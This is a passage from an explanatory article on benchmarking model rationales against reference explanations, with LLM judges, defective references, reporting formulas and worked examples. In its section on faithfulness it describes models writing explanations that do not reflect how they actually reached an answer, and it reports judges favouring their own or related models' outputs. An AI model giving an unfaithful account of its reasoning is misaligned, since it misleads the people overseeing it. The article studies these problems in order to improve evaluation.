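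A reference summary leaves out most of an article, so a judge may treat a true statement that the reference omits as an error. But on questions with a single answer, Kumar and colleagues found that a reference helped. Rationales fall between these two cases, since a question may have one answer but several good explanations.

Judges that give a single verdict on a whole answer are often stricter than people. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, compared a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with those of human raters. Of all the answers, 10.8% were accepted by people but rejected by the judge, and only 0.9% were rejected by people but accepted by the judge. People accepted 72% of the answers and the judge 62%, so the judge would understate GPT-4o's accuracy by about ten points. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the official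 answer.

*Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) shows a similar pattern in nine comparisons of three models on three question sets. The majority vote of three judges gave lower accuracy than the human majority in eight comparisons and the same accuracy in one. The largest gap was on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions: people accepted 55% of one model's answers and the judges accepted 48%. The human raters had the same references as the judges, so the difference comes from how strictly each group applied them.

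A judge's strictness also depends on which text it divides into claims. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared four sets of instructions. The first told the judge to list the answer's claims and look for each in the reference. The second told it to list the reference's claims and look for each in the answer, much as a reference-recall judge does. The third asked for both lists, and the fourth asked for an overall verdict against a rubric.

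The choice matters because each list can reveal only one kind of fault. Suppose a model explains the jar by saying that it is sealed, that vapour is less dense than water and that the reading stays the same. If the reference does not mention density, a judge that checks the answer's claims may mark the true statement about density as unsupported. A judge that checks the reference's claims would ignore any statement about density, true or false.

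Zhang tested the instructions on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need several answers. The complete answers were exact copies of the reference, and the incomplete ones covered only half of it.

| What the judge did | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked the answer's claims | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Gave an overall verdict | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Checked both sets of claims | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |
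| Checked the reference's claims | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |

Checking the reference's claims was clearly the best way to find omissions, and it used 28–29% more tokens than an overall verdict. But exact copies are unusually easy to recognise as complete. When Zhang used model-written answers, judges given the same instructions called most of the supposedly complete answers incomplete. Nobody had verified that these answers were complete, so some of the verdicts may have been right.

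On 60 items that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser standard, checking the answer's claims agreed with the labels slightly more often than giving an overall verdict did. Checking claims also worked well on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers contradict the reference instead of leaving part of it out. Benchmark designers therefore need to specify whether a good explanation must include everything in the reference or only avoid contradicting it.

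### Several references, marking schemes and controls

One way to accept alternative routes is to store several references and use the best match:

score = highest reference recall against any one of the stored rationales

A second rationale for the jar question could say in a single step that nothing enters or leaves the jar, so its mass cannot change. The student's sentence would then score 1 instead of 2/3. Using the closest of three references raised people's own scores on R4C by almost seven points, but that test used word-based matching, and the gain may be smaller with a judge that already recognises paraphrases.

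The formula has to score an explanation against the single reference rationale it matches best, not against steps combined from all of them. Otherwise an explanation could get credit for half of one argument and half of another without completing either. Every extra reference also needs checking, because one faulty rationale can give a bad explanation a high score.

A marking scheme describes what earns credit, so one scheme can cover several routes to an answer. In the ablation by Feng and colleagues, the judge agreed with people 10 to 20 points less often without a scheme. Removing either the scheme or the reference lowered agreement on all four tasks, so the two evidently supplied different information.

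A scoring scheme can make judges consistent without settling what deserves credit. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes an answer from a Thai bar examination that reaches an acceptable conclusion but does not cite section 1023/1, the decisive legal provision. Grader A, a human examiner, considered the omission almost fatal and gave the answer 1, while graders B and C gave it 7 and 8. Three language models, using a scheme with a tier for answers with a correct conclusion and acceptable reasoning, gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6.

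The models' close agreement does not show that they were right. The three graders' marks average 5.3, close to the models' scores, but that average obscures the graders' disagreement about whether the answer may omit that provision. Experts need to settle such disputes when they write the scheme. Until they do, a judge's agreement with "the experts" depends on which expert the study used.

Using several judges reduces the effect of one model's unusual verdicts. In the study by Badshah and Sajjad, a majority vote brought the judges' verdicts closer to people's in most cases. Voting cannot correct a tendency that all the judges share, such as excessive strictness.

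*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law examinations, includes controls that can reveal such a tendency. Three models from different developers grade each essay against a reference solution, and the final score is the median of their marks. As controls, the models also grade the reference solution itself, the reference solution to another case and a text that only repeats the facts for every case.

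The first control should score near the top of the scale and the other two near the bottom. If the text that repeats the facts gets half marks, a model's essay with half marks may contain no legal reasoning. If the reference solution loses marks, the judge is misapplying the reference. Builders of a rationale benchmark could add a fourth control, a correct expert explanation that reasons differently from the reference, to measure how many marks a valid alternative loses.

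## What a score against references can and cannot prove

When a model's explanation disagrees with a reference, the mistake may be in the reference. Ansari and Liza make this point about the derivations they audited, but did not measure how much such mistakes change models' scores. Simple arithmetic shows that mistakes in the references can make a worse model score higher than a better one.

### How bad references reverse a ranking

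Suppose a reference has ten steps, two of them false. Model A's answer contains all eight true steps and neither false one, so its reference recall is 0.80. Model B's answer contains seven true steps and both false ones, so its recall is 0.90. If the false steps were removed from the reference, A would score 8/8 and B 7/8.

B overtakes A because it matches two more false steps and only one fewer true step. If both models had repeated the false steps, or neither had, A would have stayed ahead. False steps therefore distort the comparison most when one model is more likely than the other to repeat them, for example because that model learned from the same source as the reference's author.

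Omissions, the most common defect in the audits that counted them, can have the same effect. Suppose a complete argument needs five steps but the reference includes only three. Model C gives four of the five, including both that the reference omits, and scores 2/3. Model D gives only the three in the reference and scores 3/3, though its argument is less complete.

### How large a lead has to be

A benchmark averages over many items, so a few bad references may not matter. Let ρ be the share of items with defective references, and let every item score lie between 0 and 1. The measured gap between A and B is then:

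measured gap = (1 − ρ) × gap on sound items + ρ × gap on defective items

The gap on defective items can't exceed 1, so those items contribute at most ρ to A's lead. If the lead is larger than ρ, the rest must come from sound items, and A is ahead on those too. Rearranging gives the smallest gap that is possible on sound items:

gap on sound items ≥ (measured gap − ρ) / (1 − ρ)

If A's measured lead is 0.05 and 2% of the items are defective, A leads by at least 0.03 on the sound items. If 10% are defective, B could lead by as much as 0.056 on the sound items. A is guaranteed to lead on the sound items only if its measured lead is larger than ρ, the share of defective items, because with a lead of exactly ρ the two models could score the same on every sound item.

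Few published leads pass this test. On MedCaseReasoning, the fine-tuned MedReason-8B scored 3.6 points higher than Qwen-2.5-7B on reference recall, while physicians found faulty reasons in 7 of the 100 cases they reviewed. That lead is smaller than the 7% defect rate, and with only 100 cases reviewed, the true rate could be as high as about 14%. Almost no realistic lead would be large enough at the defect rates of 37% to 75% that Valentino and colleagues found.

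The guarantee is usually too strict, though, because the worst case requires one model to get full marks on every defective item and the other to get nothing. If a reference has two false steps out of ten, it changes the gap between the models on that item by at most 0.2, compared with a score that gives no credit for false steps. If 30% of the items have such references, the total distortion is at most 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, not 0.30. An audit that counts false steps therefore supports a much smaller margin than one that only labels whole rationales as defective. This smaller margin doesn't cover omissions or wrong final answers, which can distort an item's score more.

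### Random and systematic defects

If chance decides which model gains from each defect, most of the gains cancel out. Suppose 50 of 500 items are defective (ρ = 0.1), and the gap on a defective item averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The shift these items cause in the overall gap then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(ρ/500), or 0.007. It will rarely exceed 0.014, compared with 0.10 in the worst case.

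Randomly reversing right and wrong marks is a little more harmful, because it multiplies the expected gap by 1 − 2ρ. The gap shrinks but keeps its direction until half the marks are reversed. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found similar robustness in a different statistic, the average correlation between the errors of ten judges (five open models, each used with two kinds of prompt). Flipping between 1% and 10% of the reference labels at random moved the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226.

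Real defects are often systematic. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for scoring the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, especially related models, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones.

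A constructed example with that 60% rate shows how far this can go. A model writes the key for 100 questions and gets 20 wrong:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the key is right (80 questions) | 76 | 72 |
| Right where the key is wrong (20 questions) | 14 | 4 |
| True score | 90 | 76 |
| Wrong in the same way as the key | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| Score against the key | 79.6 | 81.6 |

A is 14 points more accurate than B but scores two points lower. It loses credit for its 14 right answers to questions where the key is wrong, while B gains credit for matching the key's errors. B's two-point lead is far below a ρ of 20%, so it is correctly classed as unreliable under the margin formula.

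### When author, judge and model are related

In a rationale benchmark, models from the same family can write the references, judge rationales against them, and produce the rationales being judged. Agreement among these models may then reflect shared tendencies as well as sound reasoning.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied one such connection, a judge's preference for models that learned from its own text or a relative's. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, fine-tuned copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, and had the three large models judge the resulting students against one another. For each pair of students and their two teachers, they calculated:

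leakage score = average over both students of [ (win rate from its own teacher − mean win rate from both teachers) ÷ mean win rate from both teachers ]

If two students are equally good and each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins, both means are 50% and the leakage score is 20%. For the Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training text:

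| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

For evenly matched students, a score of 23.6% means that a student wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does. Every large score in the main experiment involved Gemini, and the score between the students of GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero, so models from different companies can favor similar answers. A low score for two judges does not show that either is neutral, because they could share a bias against a third model's style.

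Style explains part of the leakage. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style, leakage between the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Mathematics questions, which have a definite answer, showed the least leakage.

Later studies separated a judge's preference from the quality of the answers more carefully, since a judge may favour its own family's answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Across four families of open models, judges supported their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did, and by 6.7 points overall. For comparison, the typical gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a well-known leaderboard, was 1.09 points.

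Familiar wording may explain much of this preference. The average word probabilities that Awuni and colleagues report imply a perplexity of about 2 for text from the judge's own family and about 4 for other text. Accounting for this difference reduced their estimate of the family effect by 61%, although that does not prove that familiarity caused the effect.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers with the models' names hidden. Each judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the names reduced the average gap by only 0.09 positions, and removing the scoring criteria hardly changed it. The physicians' review is unfinished, so it is unclear which judges' rankings are closer to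 expert opinion.

Precise criteria do not remove self-preference either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a text contains no commas or a piece of code passes a test. They counted how often judges passed work that had failed. On the code tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, though it judged 97% of all tests correctly. On instructions such as avoiding commas, the preference was small and for most judges not clearly different from zero. On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of more than four points, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11.

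None of these four studies used reference rationales, so their figures do not transfer directly. A sound reference should leave the judge less room for preference, as a definite answer does in mathematics. But a judge related to the tested model can still ignore the reference. Lee and colleagues found that judges often follow their own beliefs when these conflict with the reference. If the tested model and its judge share a false belief, the judge may credit the error despite a correct reference.

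An independent judge solves only part of the problem. If the tested model's relative wrote the references, a scrupulous judge from another company will still reward the relative's choice of steps and repeat its mistakes. A panel of judges offers less protection than its size suggests, because judges share errors. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth, where r is the average correlation between its members' errors:

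effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Their ten judges, built from five open models, had an r of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were each about 92% accurate, but their r was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open models to a panel of strong ones made the errors more independent but did not produce the most accurate majority vote. The three strong models alone got 93.3% of the comparisons right, and the mixed panel of eleven got 91.5%.

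A builder can measure the effect of authorship by having two models write references for the same questions and scoring both models against both sets. In this constructed example, the judge belongs to neither family:

| | References by A | References by B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Model B | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Each model scores higher against its own references than against the other's, by 0.08 for A and 0.02 for B, and which model comes out ahead depends on whose references are used. This can't be only because A's references are easier to match, since B would then score higher on them too. The average advantage is 0.05, so a lead of that size against references from a single model is weak evidence of better reasoning. The comparison can't show which set of references is right, and finding that out requires an audit of the references.

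### Habits that people share

Human references don't come from a model in the same family as the tested one, but people share habits too. In the audit by Ansari and Liza, annotators often cited premises that did not fully support a step. A benchmark that scores models on citing the same premises as the annotator would reward these incomplete citations and might penalize a model for adding the missing premise.

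Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, describe other habits of annotators in an older form of reference, words highlighted as evidence for a label. In one example, a passage says that the album *No Way Out* appeared in 1997, and the annotator did not highlight the title, although the claim to be checked names it. In another, the annotator highlighted only one of two insults in a comment. In film reviews and similar texts, the highlights were often redundant, so a model could lose several highlighted words and still make the same prediction.

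These habits favour any model trained on rationales by the same annotators. A model fine-tuned on ECQA's rationales, for example, can learn to put the right option first. Some annotators also use language models without saying so, which can bring patterns typical of a model family into references labelled as human. A benchmark can limit these advantages by using different writers for its training and test references.

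### Why a match does not show faithfulness

Even if every reference is sound and the judge is independent and accurate, a high score doesn't show that an explanation faithfully describes how the model reached its answer. The score depends only on the text of the explanation and the text of the reference, which records someone else's reasoning, and very different processes can produce the same explanation.

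Two models could both write the expert's three steps about the sealed jar. The first reaches its answer by working out that no vapour can leave, while the second has memorised that the answer to jar puzzles is "the same as before" and adds a suitable explanation. Both score 3/3, but only the first explanation is faithful. Changing the question to an open jar would reveal the difference, because the second model would still answer that the reading stays the same. If the second model had instead written "I chose C because it is the usual answer to puzzles like this", its explanation would have been faithful but scored 0/3.

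A defender of reference scores can reasonably answer that they were never meant to reveal a model's inner process. A model that keeps producing valid steps for new questions must have some ability to construct such arguments, and matching an expert's steps is evidence of that ability. For many purposes, that ability is what matters. For example, a student who wants to understand evaporation needs a valid explanation, wherever the model got it.

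A match with the reference is stronger evidence of an ability when a model without that ability would rarely match. Suppose a competent model matches on 80% of questions and an incompetent one on 10%. A match then multiplies the odds that a model is competent by eight, which raises a 50% chance to 89%. If the references have leaked into the training data and the incompetent model matches on 70% of questions, a match raises a 50% chance only to 53%. New questions and unpublished references therefore strengthen the evidence more than a more precise judge would.

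Even strong evidence that a model is competent does not show that it used the reasoning it wrote. This matters when someone reads an explanation to find out why the model gave a particular answer, for example to check whether it relied on a hint or on an irrelevant detail about a patient. Competence is better evidence of faithfulness on hard questions that the model can't answer without writing out its steps, but showing that it needs those steps requires an experiment on the model as well as a reference.

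Carton and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on classifiers. They took human highlights from six datasets and measured how much each model's prediction depended on the marked words:

sufficiency = 1 − the fall in the predicted label's probability when the model sees only the marked words

comprehensiveness = the fall in that probability when the marked words are removed

If the probability rises instead, the fall counts as zero. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to a review being negative. The probability is 85% when the model is given only the marked words and 60% when it is given everything else. The sufficiency is 0.95 and the comprehensiveness 0.30, so the marked words are nearly enough for the prediction, but the model keeps most of that probability without them.

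For RoBERTa, the most accurate model tested, the comprehensiveness of the human highlights averaged only 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset. An explanation of RoBERTa's predictions that copied these highlights exactly would score perfectly against the human reference, even though the model could often do without the marked words. In five of the six datasets, the same highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for simpler and less accurate classifiers, so they can't have been a faithful record of how all these models worked.

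These measures also have flaws. One model labeled comments harmless by default, even when given no text, so an empty highlight scored 0.97 for sufficiency. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each score with the model's prediction for an empty text. Removing words also produces unnatural sentences, which can change a prediction for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The study tested highlights with classifiers from 2020, not written rationales with current models. It is therefore good evidence that a highlight can agree with people's choices but have little influence on a model's prediction, or the reverse, but it doesn't show how often this happens in today's reasoning traces.

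### What a benchmark should report

A bare recall of 0.74 has no clear meaning, because readers can't tell how much of it depends on the references. Five facts would let them work that out. This constructed report is for a benchmark of 2,000 physics questions:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Authorship | Model A drafted the references with the answers in view; two physics teachers corrected them |
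| Annotation schema | Numbered steps with cited premises; assumes secondary-school physics; extra true steps cost nothing |
| Audit rate | Other teachers checked 200 references chosen at random and found 16 defective (8%, plausibly 5% to 13%): 10 omissions and 6 false steps |
| Number of references | Two per question, scored against the closer one |
| Results on the audited subset | All 2,000 items: A 0.74, B 0.66. The 184 sound items: A 0.71, B 0.68 |

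A's lead of 0.08 on the whole benchmark is smaller than the upper estimate of the defect rate, 0.13, so it does not guarantee that A is ahead on the sound items. According to the authorship entry, A also drafted the references, which is another reason for concern. On the sound items, A's lead shrinks to 0.03. If the gap on individual items has a standard deviation of 0.5, the plausible range for that lead is −0.04 to 0.10, so B could be the better model.

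Small audited subsets often leave this kind of uncertainty, and a score can also depend on which items the auditors picked. El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, measured this effect on a test of social bias with about 2,000 questions about images. One model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across five subsets that each contained half the questions, and 2.9 points across five subsets that each contained about an eighth. A builder should draw the audit sample at random, publish the list of audited items and give an interval with each score. With the same standard deviation of 0.5, distinguishing a lead of 0.03 from zero takes about 1,070 sound items.
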